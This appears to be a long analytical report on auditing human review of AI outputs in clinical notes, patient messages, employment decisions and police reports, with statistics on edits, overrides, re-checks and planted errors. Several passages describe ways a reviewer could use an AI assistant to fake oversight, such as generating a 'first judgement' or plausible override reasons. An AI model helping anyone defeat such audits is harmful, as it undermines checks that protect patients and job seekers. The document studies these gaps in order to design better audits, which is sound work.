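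Clinically significant errors appeared in 138 of the software's drafts, in 32 notes after transcriptionists' corrections and in 17 after doctors signed. *For the record*, a review of AI scribes and similar tools, attributes this fall from 63.6% of notes to 7.8% to human review. Most of the fall came from the transcriptionists' corrections. Doctors then reduced the number of significant errors from 41 to 21. An AI scribe's draft normally goes straight to the doctor, who may or may not read it more carefully than text a professional has already corrected.

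An experiment by Biro and colleagues shows more directly that people can edit a draft and miss its main fault. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal* reports that 20 primary care physicians reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients' messages, four of which contained errors. At least 13 of the 20 missed each error, and only one corrected all four. One draft treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

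Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* also reports that between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent the faulty drafts unedited. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least 20% (65 − 45) must have edited each faulty draft and left the error in. More than a third of the edited versions (20 ÷ 55) were therefore still faulty. The experiment was small and used fictitious patients, so the rates may differ in practice.

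### Corrections and changes of style

Auditors could learn more from edits by looking at what changed. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) classified 713 edits in 200 notes by 73 clinicians at the University of California, Irvine, and an edit could belong to several categories. Tests, procedures and orders featured in 40.0% of edits, symptoms in 30.3%, medication in 27.3% and diagnoses in 25.9%. Terminology featured in only 11.6% and language style in 7.2%.

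These figures don't show that most edits correct mistakes, because the clinical categories include any change to clinical information. Expanding "cramping" to "cramping at night" counts as much as correcting a drug's name. The researchers did not have the recordings and did not check which version was right. They also sampled only notes with edits, so their figures can't show how often clinicians leave a draft unedited.

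The line between substance and style is also unclear. The study classed a change from "due to" to "likely due to" as style, although the added word could stop another doctor from treating a suspected cause as established. The eight people who classified the edits agreed only moderately, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.57, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

A larger study from the same health system found that clinicians cut a lot of text. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (Cho, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared the vocabulary of 71,173 draft note sections with the final versions. The final versions had 28% fewer everyday health terms and 29% fewer clinical terms. If clinicians had mainly been translating everyday language into medical language, clinical terms should have increased. Direct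 replacements, such as "hypertension" for "high blood pressure", accounted for only about 1% of the everyday terms that clinicians removed.

Of the 207 clinicians with more than ten sections in the data, four showed no change in this vocabulary in any section. An auditor might reasonably start with these four, but the method could miss a corrected dose or date, and they may have used the scribe only for sections it handled well.

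For *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the Irvine researchers interviewed 30 clinicians about why they make edits.

| Reason for editing | Clinicians who mentioned it (of 30) |
|---|---|
| Make the note professional and quick to read | 26 |
| Add detail that the specialty requires | 25 |
| Meet billing, legal and evidence standards | 25 |
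| Correct inaccuracies | 17 |

The counts show how many clinicians gave each reason, not how many edits each reason led to. Some had corrected serious mistakes in drafts, including a spouse's transplant attributed to the patient. Others edited to protect themselves, for example by writing "low suspicion for lupus" in case a confident denial later proved wrong. Several added details to justify a bill or satisfy an insurer.

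All of these edits are evidence that somebody read the changed passage, but a doctor who adds a sentence about counselling to support the bill may never have looked at the medication list. An edit is better evidence of checking if it corrects a fact that someone else can verify. Changing "pills" to "medication" takes no knowledge of the patient. In one of the Irvine examples, however, the draft recorded a dose of the epilepsy drug Keppra as "one pump" and the clinician changed it to 500 mg, which an auditor could compare with the prescription.

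The interviews suggest another reason a careful doctor might make few edits. Some clinicians had learned to say their findings aloud during the visit, such as "lungs are clear", so that the scribe would include them. A doctor who does this well has less to add afterwards.

An AI assistant can now make both kinds of edit. Given the draft and the patient's chart, it can correct the Keppra dose, shorten a few sentences and replace some everyday terms. It makes these changes through the doctor's account, so even a corrected dose no longer shows that the doctor read the note.

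### AI-drafted replies to patients

Doctors and nurses can also ignore an AI draft and write their own text. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) used EHR logs to study 75 health professionals in New York City who received AI-drafted replies to patients' messages between October 2023 and August 2024. They used 19.4% of the drafts. Use rose from 12% to 20% after changes to the AI's instructions.

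Four out of five drafts went unused, but many of them reflected no disagreement with what the AI wrote. According to NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*, a draft counted as used if the professional clicked "Start with Draft". This measure missed people who read a good draft and then typed a shorter reply, and it included people who clicked the button and deleted every word. The system also drafted replies to messages that nobody answered, which made up 80% of the total.

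Professionals preferred short, informative drafts, and physicians liked a different tone from support staff. Using a draft saved only 24 seconds on a typical reply (331 seconds instead of 355), so they had little reason to use one that didn't suit them. Low use is therefore reasonable evidence that people were writing their own replies, but it doesn't reliably show that they were catching the AI's errors.

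Sending a draft unchanged can be the right decision. In an earlier study of replies drafted by OpenAI's GPT-4, Mass General Brigham found that 58% were acceptable without editing and 7% would have been unsafe unedited. Yet *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that clinicians in live trials needed to edit nearly all the drafts they used. The settings differed, but some of those edits were probably about preference. On the GPT-4 figures, a hospital that treated every unedited reply as a failure of oversight would be wrong more than half the time.

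### What override rate to expect

Override rates have the same ambiguity as edits, but an auditor who knows how often the AI is wrong can interpret them better. The expected rate is

override rate = e × c + (1 − e) × f

where e is the share of AI outputs that are wrong, c is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer overrides, and f is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer overrides by mistake.

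Suppose an official reviews 1,000 recommendations about job seekers and 5% of them are wrong. The official overrides 40 of the 50 wrong ones (80%) and mistakenly overrides 19 of the 950 correct ones (2%). The expected override rate is therefore 5.9%.

Very different reviewers can produce the same override rate. Each row below gives a rate of 5%, which would match the 95% agreement rate of the Spanish police officers who used VioGén.

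| AI outputs that are wrong | Errors the reviewer catches | Correct outputs overridden | Errors accepted per 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| 10% | 50% | 0% | 50 |
| 20% | 25% | 0% | 150 |
| 10% | 5% | 5% | 95 |

The last row describes someone who overrides 5% of cases at random.

A very low override rate can still be strong evidence of poor review. Even if every override is justified, the share of the AI's errors that the official catches can't exceed the override rate divided by the AI's error rate. If the AI is wrong in 10% of cases and the official overrides it in 2%, the official catches at most 20% of the errors. A high override rate isn't similarly strong evidence of good review, because the official may be overriding the wrong cases.

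This calculation needs an up-to-date error rate for the same kind of case. Suppose a reviewer always catches 80% of errors and mistakenly overrides 1% of correct outputs. If a new version of the AI cuts its error rate from 10% to 2%, the reviewer's expected override rate falls from 8.9% to 2.6%, although the reviewer is as careful as before. Small samples add to the difficulty, because at a rate of 2.6% this reviewer has about a 27% chance of making no overrides in 50 cases.

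Checking whether overrides were right is more informative than counting them. The official with the 5.9% rate was right in 40 of 59 overrides, or 68%. An official who overrode cases at random would be right in about 5%, because that is how often the AI is wrong. This comparison distinguishes a reviewer who can recognise errors from one who is guessing, but an auditor also has to examine accepted recommendations to find the errors the reviewer missed.

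### Why override targets fail

An employment office worried that officials approve AI recommendations automatically might require them to override at least 5%. Suppose each official handles 200 cases a month and the AI is wrong in 2% of them. A perfect reviewer would override four recommendations, but the target requires ten. To meet it, the reviewer has to change six correct recommendations, which could give six job seekers the wrong level of support.

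An official who reads nothing can meet the target by choosing ten cases at random. On average, those ten would include only 0.2 of the month's four errors. A more calculating official would choose changes that nobody is likely to object to, such as moving people into a category with more support. An AI assistant could select suitable cases and write a plausible reason for each.

Requiring a minimum number of edits would fail in the same way, since a doctor could meet the requirement by changing "pills" to "medication". Discouraging overrides, as some managers in the Polish employment service did, gives advisers a reason to accept recommendations they think are wrong.

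As with review times, an office can avoid setting a target and use unusual rates only to decide whose cases to examine.

### Judging the case before seeing the AI's answer

*DOCUEVAL*, the document-evaluation tool, requires reviewers to complete their own evaluation before they can see the AI's. It then shows the two side by side, highlights the differences, and links the AI's reasons to passages in the document.

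Recording an official's judgement before they see the AI's recommendation preserves disagreements that an override rate would hide. Suppose an official assesses 100 job seekers this way and disagrees with the AI on 15 of them. After seeing the recommendations, the official switches to the AI's answer in 12 cases and keeps the original answer in 3. An ordinary system would record only a 3% override rate. With the first judgements on file, the office can also examine the 12 switches. If the official was originally right in 8 of them, seeing the AI's answer made the decisions worse overall.

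Agreement between the first judgement and the AI needs a baseline. Suppose the AI puts 70% of job seekers in the middle category, 20% in the category with the least support and 10% in the one with the most. An official who always enters "middle" will agree with it 70% of the time without reading a file. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

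For that official, observed and chance agreement are both 70%, so kappa is zero. An official who uses the three categories as often as the AI does would agree with it by chance in 54% of cases (0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1²). If the two agree in 85% of cases, kappa is about 0.67. A kappa of 0.67 is evidence that the answers depend on the cases, but not that they are correct.

The main drawback is the extra time. If an official needs ten minutes to assess a case from scratch and three to check a recommendation, 30 cases take five hours instead of an hour and a half, plus the time to compare each assessment with the AI's. The published account of DOCUEVAL demonstrates the tool on a simulated review of one research paper, and does not measure how long the process takes or whether it catches more errors.

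The design suits some kinds of work better than others. A doctor who had to write a full note before seeing the scribe's draft would gain almost nothing from the scribe. The doctor could instead record only the diagnosis and any changes to medication first. An employment office could ask for a first judgement in a random tenth of cases. Reviewers in a hurry may still enter a careless answer just to see the AI's. Others may become attached to their first answer and reject a better one from the AI.

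An official can also give the job seeker's file to a second AI assistant, copy its answer into the form as the first judgement, and then open the office's recommendation. The log correctly shows that the entry came before the recommendation, but the official has not judged the case. The copied answers would vary from case to case and could produce a respectable kappa.

An official's AI assistant might also agree with the office's AI when it is wrong, because different models tend to make the same mistakes, as Hossain and colleagues found. If both misread an employment certificate in the same way, the office would record the error as confirmed by independent human judgement. An auditor could look for officials whose first answers repeat the AI's mistakes unusually often. But some certificates confuse people too, so this pattern would justify a closer look at an official's work but wouldn't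 prove that an assistant did it.

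## Original material and independent re-checks

An official can have an AI assistant supply the reasons, edits and even the first judgement on a case, but the assistant can't change the employment certificate the job seeker already sent in, provided the office keeps the original out of the official's reach. The same applies to the recording of a medical visit, the scribe's first draft, and the code an AI agent submitted before an engineer opened it.

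On its own, none of this material is evidence of a review. The recording exists whether or not the doctor reads the draft, so its existence has a likelihood ratio of one. The recording becomes useful when someone compares it with what the doctor signed, because the comparison can reveal mistakes that a real review should have caught.

### Comparing a signed note with the recording

In *Policy brief*, an article in npj Digital Medicine, Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025) recommend random audits that compare the audio of visits with the signed notes. They also want hospitals to switch off any setting that accepts drafts automatically. They worry that hospitals will use AI scribes to pad notes and raise bills.

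They don't describe how such an audit would work, but two later proposals fill in most of the steps. In *Using ambient AI in clinical consultations*, Misrai, Bruchon and colleagues (2026) propose that auditors choose visits at random, with separate samples for different levels of clinical risk, and add any visit that involved a predefined warning event. In *A prebill control plane for record integrity*, Smith and Judeh (2026) propose that a clinician or documentation specialist break a finished record into separate factual statements and mark each as supported, unsupported or indeterminate. Neither proposal has been through a full trial, and one affiliation listed on the second is a documentation company.

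An auditor who also has the scribe's first draft might produce a table like this one for an invented visit:

| Statement in the signed note | On the recording | In the scribe's draft | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chest pain | The patient says so | Yes | Supported |
| Takes metformin twice a day | The patient says once a day | Yes | Unsupported |
| Advised to stop smoking | Nobody mentions smoking | No | Unsupported |
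| Lungs clear | Nobody mentions the lungs | No | Indeterminate |

The metformin error is evidence against a careful review, because the scribe made it and the doctor left it in. The auditor should still check the prescription, since the patient may have misremembered. The doctor added the smoking advice, so it doesn't show that the doctor failed to read the draft, but advice has to be spoken and the recording contains none. The doctor also added the lung finding, perhaps after listening to the chest in silence.

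Smith and Judeh leave indeterminate statements out of their main measure and report them separately:

unsupported-statement rate = unsupported ÷ (supported + unsupported)

A note with 34 supported statements, 2 unsupported and 4 indeterminate would have an unsupported rate of 2 ÷ 36, or 5.6%, with the indeterminate statements excluded. This procedure starts from the note, so it can't find omissions. To find those, the auditor has to listen to the whole visit and list what a good note should contain.

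A perfect score, like an unedited note, doesn't show whether anyone reviewed the draft. The auditor can learn about the review only from drafts that contained something to correct.

In the Melbourne emergency department study, Akhlaghi and colleagues kept the transcript, the first draft and the final note, so they could check where doctors' additions to the drafts came from. Of the 872 additions, 722 (83%) contained information that was already in the transcript but that the scribe had left out. The other 150 came from somewhere else, such as the patient's chart or an examination, so an assistant working only from the transcript could not have included them. The split is approximate because the researchers used language-model methods to match additions with differently worded passages in the transcript.

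A transcript is quicker to search than a recording, but it is also AI-generated. *For the record* describes a test in which speech recognition software turned an instruction to wear an orthodontic facemask for at least 16 hours a day into a minimum of ten minutes. An auditor who had only that transcript would mark "ten minutes" as supported. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* adds that software can attribute correctly transcribed words to the wrong speaker, which may turn a doctor's question into a symptom the patient reported. Auditors therefore need the audio for at least some of the visits they check.

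Doctors can influence the recording too. Misrai and colleagues warn that people who expect an audit may start speaking for the auditor's benefit. A doctor who says "lungs clear" without listening to the patient's lungs creates a recording that supports the note.

### Recordings that no longer exist

*AI for Medical Notes and Coding*, a short briefing published by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) in July 2026, warned that some of these tools "may not store patient recordings and transcripts". That could limit healthcare providers' ability to check the tools' accuracy themselves. GAO did not estimate how many products this affects.

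Where recordings exist, they are often kept only briefly. UCLA Health keeps audio and transcripts for 14 days, and Microsoft keeps files from its AI scribe for up to 90, according to The Star's *Your doctor is using AI to take notes. What could go wrong?* (2026), a reprint from the New York Times. IPCSG's *Digital Exhaust or Digital Gold?* (2025), a patient blog's summary of a New England Journal of Medicine article by Goodman and Morgan, reports that most US institutions, and perhaps all, delete transcripts once the note is final. Hospitals don't publish their policies, so this estimate is based on conversations with colleagues and in professional networks.

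There are good reasons to delete recordings. *For the record* cites research in which 81.6% of patients agreed to an AI scribe after a brief explanation, but only 55.3% did after a fuller one that covered data storage and the companies involved. Some patients said they would withhold information. *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways* points out that patients also talk about relatives and friends, who have not consented. Every stored recording also adds to the data that could be stolen. NHS Scotland's guidance, quoted in *Regulating the drafting fiction*, is that data from clinical sessions should be "automatically deleted" unless there is a legal or operational need to keep it.

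Hospitals also worry about lawsuits. *The Ethics of AI Scribes as Epistemic Agents* notes the legal risk when a court can obtain a transcript that differs from the final note. In Epstein Becker Green's *Jim Flynn and Alaap Shah Quoted in Healthcare IT News*, James Flynn, a lawyer who advises health systems, similarly warns about keeping too much material, but accepts that supporting material may be useful for audits.

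The legal argument for deleting every recording is weaker than the privacy argument. Deletion protects the patient's private life, but a hospital that deletes a recording because it might contradict the note is protecting itself, especially when the note is wrong. Deletion can also hurt the hospital, because a transcript may support the doctor's account and patients increasingly make their own recordings.

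Misrai and colleagues suggest a compromise in which a hospital keeps the audio for a short, fixed period, uses it for quality checks and then permanently deletes it. The hospital would have to choose its sample within that period, because an auditor who arrived at the end of the year would find almost no recordings left to check. With a 14-day limit, it could pick 15 of the week's 1,000 signed notes every Friday, keep their recordings until the audit was finished and let the other 985 expire on schedule.

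IPCSG also reports a suggestion to permanently strip transcripts of anything that links them to a patient or clinician. That would remove much of the legal risk, but nobody could then match a transcript to the note a doctor signed, so the hospital would need to compare the two beforehand.

### Police reports and Draft One

Police forces have less reason to delete the original material, because a report can help send someone to prison. Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, sells Draft One, a tool that uses a language model to draft police reports from body-camera audio. The officer edits the draft, signs a statement that they reviewed it, and submits it or pastes it into the department's own system.

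The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, investigated Axon's Draft One in July 2025 using public records and the company's manuals. It found that the tool kept neither the first draft nor any later version, so the draft was gone once an officer had copied the text and closed the window. If the final report contained a false statement, nobody could tell from the records whether the officer or the AI had written it.

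An Axon product manager openly told an audience of potential users that "we don't store the original draft and that's by design", and explained that the company didn't want to create "disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. A colleague compared Draft One to a word processor, since nobody expects officers to save every version of a report they type. EFF answered that a Draft One report has two authors, while a typed report has one, which seems right. The first AI draft shows which words the officer didn't write, whereas an earlier version of a typed report shows only how the officer's own wording changed.

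The audit log recorded that an officer had requested a draft and signed the statement, but not what the officer changed. The police department in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that it could not list the reports written with Draft One. The Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office in Florida found more than 3,000 such reports from about four months, but only because it required a sentence disclosing the use of AI, and staff could search for that sentence.

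Stanley (2024), in *Police Departments Shouldn't Allow Officers to Use AI to Draft Police Reports*, a paper for the American Civil Liberties Union, warns that when a report is an AI summary of body-camera footage, the officer's memory is lost as a separate source of evidence. Reading the summary may also alter what the officer remembers. Stanley would prefer officers to record a spoken account, have software transcribe it, and keep the audio. If they did so before seeing any footage or AI text, the department would have an independent account to compare with both.

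Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026), dated 18 May, describes a wider set of safeguards:

- Officers type their name under a statement that they have reviewed the report in detail and are willing to testify to its accuracy.
- Departments can have the software insert absurd sentences, which officers must remove before they can submit the report.
- Departments can require officers to change between 10% and 40% of the words.
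- Draft One is off by default for felonies and arrests, though departments can turn it on.

The log also records the incident type, so a supervisor can see if an officer was refused a draft and then relabelled the incident to get one. Administrators can now run a report on Draft One use across the department.

Departments choose whether to use the two safeguards that force officers to edit. According to Stanley, Axon's chief executive conceded that most agencies would not use the one that inserts absurd sentences. Like any editing target, the word requirement can be met without substantive edits, because moving words around counts as a change.

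Axon also announced a feature, due in December 2025, that lets US agencies keep the original draft. It is off by default and does not save later edits. The original draft may also include details that the officer typed or dictated before Draft One wrote anything. Axon records that an officer added details, but not what they were. If the draft mentions a raised fist, the detail could have come from the audio or from the officer. Listening to the footage may not settle which, because Axon advises officers to describe events aloud while the camera is running, so the audio may include the officer's version too.

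### California's law on first drafts

Axon introduced the feature in response to new legislation. California's Senate Bill 524 became law on 10 October 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB524* (2025). It is now section 13663 of the state's Penal Code, which Public.Law's *Penal Code section 13663* dates to 1 January 2026 and listed as current in August. The full text is in AGORA's *California SB 524*, part of an archive of AI laws. Police agencies must have a policy under which any report written wholly or partly with AI names the program and discloses its use. The officer must sign to verify that they reviewed the report and that its facts are true. The agency has to keep two things for as long as it keeps the report:

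- the first draft, defined as the initial text produced solely by AI;
- an audit trail that identifies the person who used the AI and any footage it drew on.

The California Public Defenders Association, whose members represent people accused of crimes, sponsored the bill, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. When the governor signed it, EFF welcomed the requirement to keep first drafts because it would let judges, defence lawyers and auditors easily see who wrote which parts of a report.

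Comparing the draft with the report shows what changed, but an officer could have asked another AI assistant to make the changes. The law also requires agencies to identify the footage, but this section of it doesn't require them to keep the footage as long as the report. If they delete it sooner, the audit trail will point to a recording that no longer exists. The section also doesn't require anyone to compare the draft with the report.

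Departments can set Axon's system to delete drafts automatically when the related footage expires, and Axon warns departments that must keep reports for longer not to turn this on. A California agency that missed the warning could lose a draft it was legally required to keep.

### A second reviewer who hasn't seen the first answer

Original material also allows an independent re-check, in which a second reviewer examines the same case from the start without seeing the first reviewer's conclusion. In the employment office, another official would receive the job seeker's documents but not the AI's recommendation, the chosen category or the decision letter. Checking that the letter makes sense would be much quicker, but it would mostly test the quality of the letter.

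The second reviewer should not see automated warnings first either. Misrai and colleagues point out that auditors, like doctors, can anchor on a machine's interpretation. When auditors disagree, they would bring in another independent reviewer and resolve the disagreement formally. They would also let the clinician contest any finding before it goes on file. They want these audits kept separate from discipline, because doctors who fear punishment may change how they talk to patients.

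When problems are rare, two reviewers can agree on most cases even if they seldom flag the same ones. Suppose two officials each examine the same 1,000 cases and each flag 50 as wrongly decided. They flag 10 of the same cases and both pass 910, so they agree on 92% of all cases but on only 10 of the 90 that at least one of them flagged. If each had flagged 50 cases at random, they would have agreed on 90.5% on average. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only 0.16.

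Agreement also depends on how hard the task is. In the Melbourne study, a second investigator repeated the data extraction for a tenth of the cases and matched the first perfectly. The task was to copy finished notes out of the hospital's system, so the result is good evidence of accurate copying but little evidence of how often two people would agree on whether a note was right.

Breast screening offers some of the best evidence on second readers. In England, two people read each mammogram, and centres commonly send disagreements to arbitration. *Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (Taylor-Phillips and colleagues, 2018) analysed a year of results for 805,206 women. The second reader alone spotted 627 of the 7,055 cancers detected (8.9%). Arbitration also reduced the share of women called back for tests to 4.08%, from the 4.76% who would have been called back if the first reader had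 decided alone.

Some of those second readers could see the first reader's decision. Cooper and colleagues (2022) used data from the same research programme in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* and found that second readers were more likely to agree with a decision to call a woman back if they could see it. Hiding the first decision slightly reduced the number of women called back, with no clear effect on how many cancers were found.

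These trained specialists knew their work mattered and still missed cancers that a colleague saw. An error found in a re-check therefore does not prove that the first reviewer skipped the work.

Two people's checks are not independent if both rely on the same assistant. Two officials who each miss one error in five when working unaided will both miss a given error only 4% of the time, provided their mistakes are unrelated. If they instead copy their answers from an assistant that misses one error in five, they will both miss it 20% of the time, and the office will record that they agreed. The AI Act's requirement that two people separately confirm a biometric match would likewise lose much of its value if both relied on the same assistant.

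A second AI tool can't easily replace a second person, even when it gives different answers. *For the record* reports that when several AI scribes processed the same visit, only 35.8% of their statements were consistent. A hospital that used one scribe to check another would have to sort through a long list of differences, many of them about what to include.

### How many cases to re-check

Nobody can re-check everything, so an organisation needs to know how large a sample to take. If it picks cases at random from a large number, the chance of exposing at least one empty review is

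1 − (1 − p × d)ⁿ

where p is the share of reviews that are empty, d is the chance that a re-check exposes an empty one, and n is the number of re-checks. If 5% of reviews are empty and a re-check always exposes them, each check has a 95% chance of finding nothing. The chance that 59 checks all find nothing is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%, so 59 checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one. If a re-check exposes only half of the empty reviews it meets, the organisation needs 119.

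| Share of reviews that are empty | Re-check always exposes them | Exposes half | Exposes one in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 59 | 299 |
| 5% | 59 | 119 | 598 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 | 2,995 |

The last column may be the most realistic. When the AI's answer was right, a reviewer who approved it without looking reached the same result as one who studied it, so a re-check finds nothing wrong. If the AI is wrong in 10% of cases, even perfect re-checks can expose at most one in ten approvals given without looking. At 20 minutes each, 59 re-checks take about 20 hours and 598 take about 200.

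The formula also treats exposure as certain, but real reviewers miss errors too. If an AI is wrong in 10% of cases and 50 of 1,000 reviews are empty, the empty reviews let through 5 errors. If the other 950 reviewers catch 80% of the errors they meet, they let through 19. A re-check is therefore five times as likely to find an error after an empty review as after a real one, but about four in five of the missed errors got through real reviews, because real reviews are much more common.

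Re-checks are therefore better at measuring how many errors get through than at proving that a particular person didn't look. The number of errors that get through may matter more to a patient or a job seeker.

If 59 random re-checks find no empty reviews, and each would have exposed one if it were there, the true share of empty reviews is probably below 5%, but it may not be zero. This result applies to the officials as a group. If one of 20 officials with equal workloads skips every review, the 59 checks will include about three of that official's cases. To be as sure about each official, the office would need 59 checks per person, or 1,180 in all.

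Auditors can find more problems per check by targeting suspicious or high-risk cases. They should report those results separately from the random sample, because suspicious cases are likely to contain more errors than ordinary ones.

### What happens afterwards

Later events sometimes show whether a decision was right. A patient returns with the illness that the note ruled out, a program fails after an engineer approved it, or a job seeker wins an appeal. A well-written rationale for approving the program doesn't prevent it from failing. IPCSG mentions a British patient who was invited to diabetes screening because an AI tool had put false diagnoses in his record. The invitation was good evidence that nobody had corrected the record in time, regardless of what the sign-off showed.

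Bad outcomes are usually too rare to use for judging individual reviewers. Suppose 1% of code changes cause a serious failure after a real review and 2% do so after an empty one. Even if a company knew which reviews were empty, it would need about 2,300 changes with each kind of review to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. One engineer might take years to approve that many, and the AI agent writing the code would have changed several times by then.

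Outcomes also depend on things other than how carefully doctors check their notes. Smith and Judeh suggest that hospitals track refusals by insurers and later corrections to records, but only as a secondary signal that lags behind the work. Dai and colleagues report that in October 2025 the insurer Cigna began automatically reducing many claims for complex visits by one level unless the documentation clearly supported them. A hospital could therefore see more of its bills cut that autumn even if its doctors were checking as carefully as before.

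A job seeker who wrongly receives less support may not know that they could have been placed in another category, and so won't appeal. Successful appeals therefore show that some decisions were wrong, but not how many others were.

When a bad outcome appears, the original material can help explain it. If a patient falls ill because of a wrong dose, an auditor with the recording and the first draft can find out whether the doctor misspoke, the scribe transcribed the dose incorrectly, or someone introduced the mistake while editing. But if the illness takes a year to appear, a hospital that deletes its recordings after 14 days will have only the signed note.

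## Planted errors and unaided questioning

If a reviewer approves a case without looking, a re-check can expose this only if the AI made a mistake in that case. Instead of waiting for a mistake, an organisation can put a known one, or planted error, into the review queue and see whether the reviewer catches it. *Human review*, from the UK's data-protection regulator, the ICO, lists a similar method among the options organisations could consider for automated decisions about people. It describes "mystery shopping exercises", which give reviewers deliberately misleading information.

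### Setting up the test

Suppose the employment office wants to test the officials who confirm AI recommendations. An auditor first reviews past appeals and corrections to learn which mistakes the AI makes. It might misread the date a job ended, or count two years of caring for a parent as unemployment. The auditor plants a mistake like this in a case and changes the recommendation to match. The auditor leaves the job seeker's own documents unchanged, so an official who compares them with the recommendation can find the mistake.

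A program should choose the cases using random numbers, because an AI assistant asked to choose may keep picking the same one. In *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI*, Ipeirotis and Rizakos (2026) told an AI examiner to pick one of eight case studies at random, and at first it picked the same one in 6 of 7 exams.

Software holds back the official's decision on a test case so that no letter goes out. The auditor records whether the official changed the recommendation and whether the reason related to the planted fault. The auditor then removes the fault, and the official decides the real case.

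The auditor also has to count false alarms, because an official who rejected every recommendation would catch every fault. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), which tests AI systems that review scientific papers, includes an unaltered copy of each paper for this reason. Three other copies contain up to four errors each, ranging from subtle to blatant. Putting all the errors, up to twelve, into one copy would have made it much less like an ordinary paper.

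### Catching eight out of ten

Suppose the office plants ten faults and sets a pass mark of eight. If p is the share of faults a reviewer catches, the chance of passing is

P(at least 8 of 10) = 45p⁸(1 − p)² + 10p⁹(1 − p) + p¹⁰

The terms are the probabilities of catching exactly eight, nine and ten faults. A careful reviewer who catches 80% of faults passes with probability about 0.68. A careless one who catches 20% passes with probability about 0.00008, or roughly once in 13,000 tests. A pass is therefore about 8,700 times as likely from the careful reviewer as from the careless one. This likelihood ratio was only 9 for the old written rationale.

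Failing is weaker evidence, because the careful reviewer fails about a third of the time. With a lower pass mark, fewer careful reviewers would fail, and nearly all careless ones still would.

| Share of faults the reviewer catches | Chance of catching at least 5 of 10 | Chance of catching at least 8 of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 99.4% | 68% |
| 60% | 83% | 17% |
| 20% | 3.3% | 0.008% |

The auditor can learn more from the number of catches than from a pass or fail. If careful reviewers catch 80% of planted errors and all others catch 20%, each catch multiplies the odds that a reviewer is careful by 4, and each miss divides them by 4. Someone with seven catches and three misses fails the test, but that result still multiplies the odds by 256 (4⁷ ÷ 4³).

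The calculation assumes two types of reviewer, which is a simplification. It also assumes that the ten faults are equally hard to catch and that catching one doesn't change the chance of catching another. If all ten are wrong dates, a reviewer who always checks dates will catch them all and one who never does will catch none, so the auditor learns little more from ten faults than from one. To apply the result to ordinary work, the auditor must also assume that the reviewer catches real faults as often as planted ones, can't tell which are planted, and works without an AI assistant.

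### False threats in airport baggage

Airports have used planted errors for decades. In 2000, Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* reported that the US Federal Aviation Administration was introducing software that tests baggage screeners by adding a fictional X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the picture of a passenger's bag. The software records whether the screener presses a button. A screener who presses it learns at once whether the threat was fictional. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without the added image.

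*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.2 million fictional threat images that 728 screeners at a European airport saw over four years. It compared the screeners' scores on these images with the results of about 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners found 79% of the real items. Those who scored one standard deviation above average on the fictional images had nearly 1.5 times the odds of finding a real item.

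Fictional threats are therefore a reasonable guide to which screeners are better at finding real ones. However, screeners caught a larger share of the fictional images than of the real items, so a screener who catches 90% of the images won't necessarily catch 90% of real threats.

Scores for individuals also need a lot of data. Reliability, in the statistical sense, is the share of the variation in people's scores that comes from real differences between them rather than chance. Screeners needed about 100 images each to reach 0.7, which is enough for a first indication. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 before a score has consequences for someone, which took 214 images on average. A standard formula predicts how reliability changes with the length of a test:

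new reliability = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here r is the original reliability and k is the new length divided by the old one. If a test with 100 images has a reliability of 0.7, one with ten has a reliability of about 0.19. Ten faults are enough to distinguish a reviewer who catches 80% from one who catches 20%, but the screeners' detection rates were much closer together than that.

If one case in 50 contained a fault, an official who handles 200 cases a month would meet four faults a month. Collecting ten results would take two and a half months, and collecting 100 would take more than two years. Most offices could therefore use the test to estimate how well a team catches errors, or to find someone who hardly checks the cases, but not to rank individual officials. In Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, each tester was given only one, so the results measured the group and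 provided almost no information about any one person.

### Faults that are too easy

In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 screeners rated 600 of the fictional images and judged 34% to have a visible flaw or an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% when the software put the threat among loose items in a tray and 8% when it put the threat in a bag. Screeners may learn to look for signs that an image is fake instead of looking for weapons.

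Buser and colleagues found that screeners' scores at one airport rose over four years, perhaps because the screeners improved or because they came to recognize the images. The researchers suggest replacing the easiest images when the average score approaches 90%.

Planted errors can be too easy to find even when they look natural. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers to test AI reviewing systems. The first set of errors was too basic to be useful for comparing the systems. Litvak made the test harder by deleting text as well as changing it, for example by removing the sentence that explained how a study calculated its main measure.

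Omissions are probably hard for people to notice too. *For the record* points out that a clinician checking an AI-drafted note has to recognise what is absent. A hospital that planted only wrong statements could therefore overestimate how well its doctors check notes. Draft One's optional "obvious errors", described in OFFICER Magazine's *Reporting Live* (2024), are even easier to notice, and show little more than whether a police officer skimmed the report.

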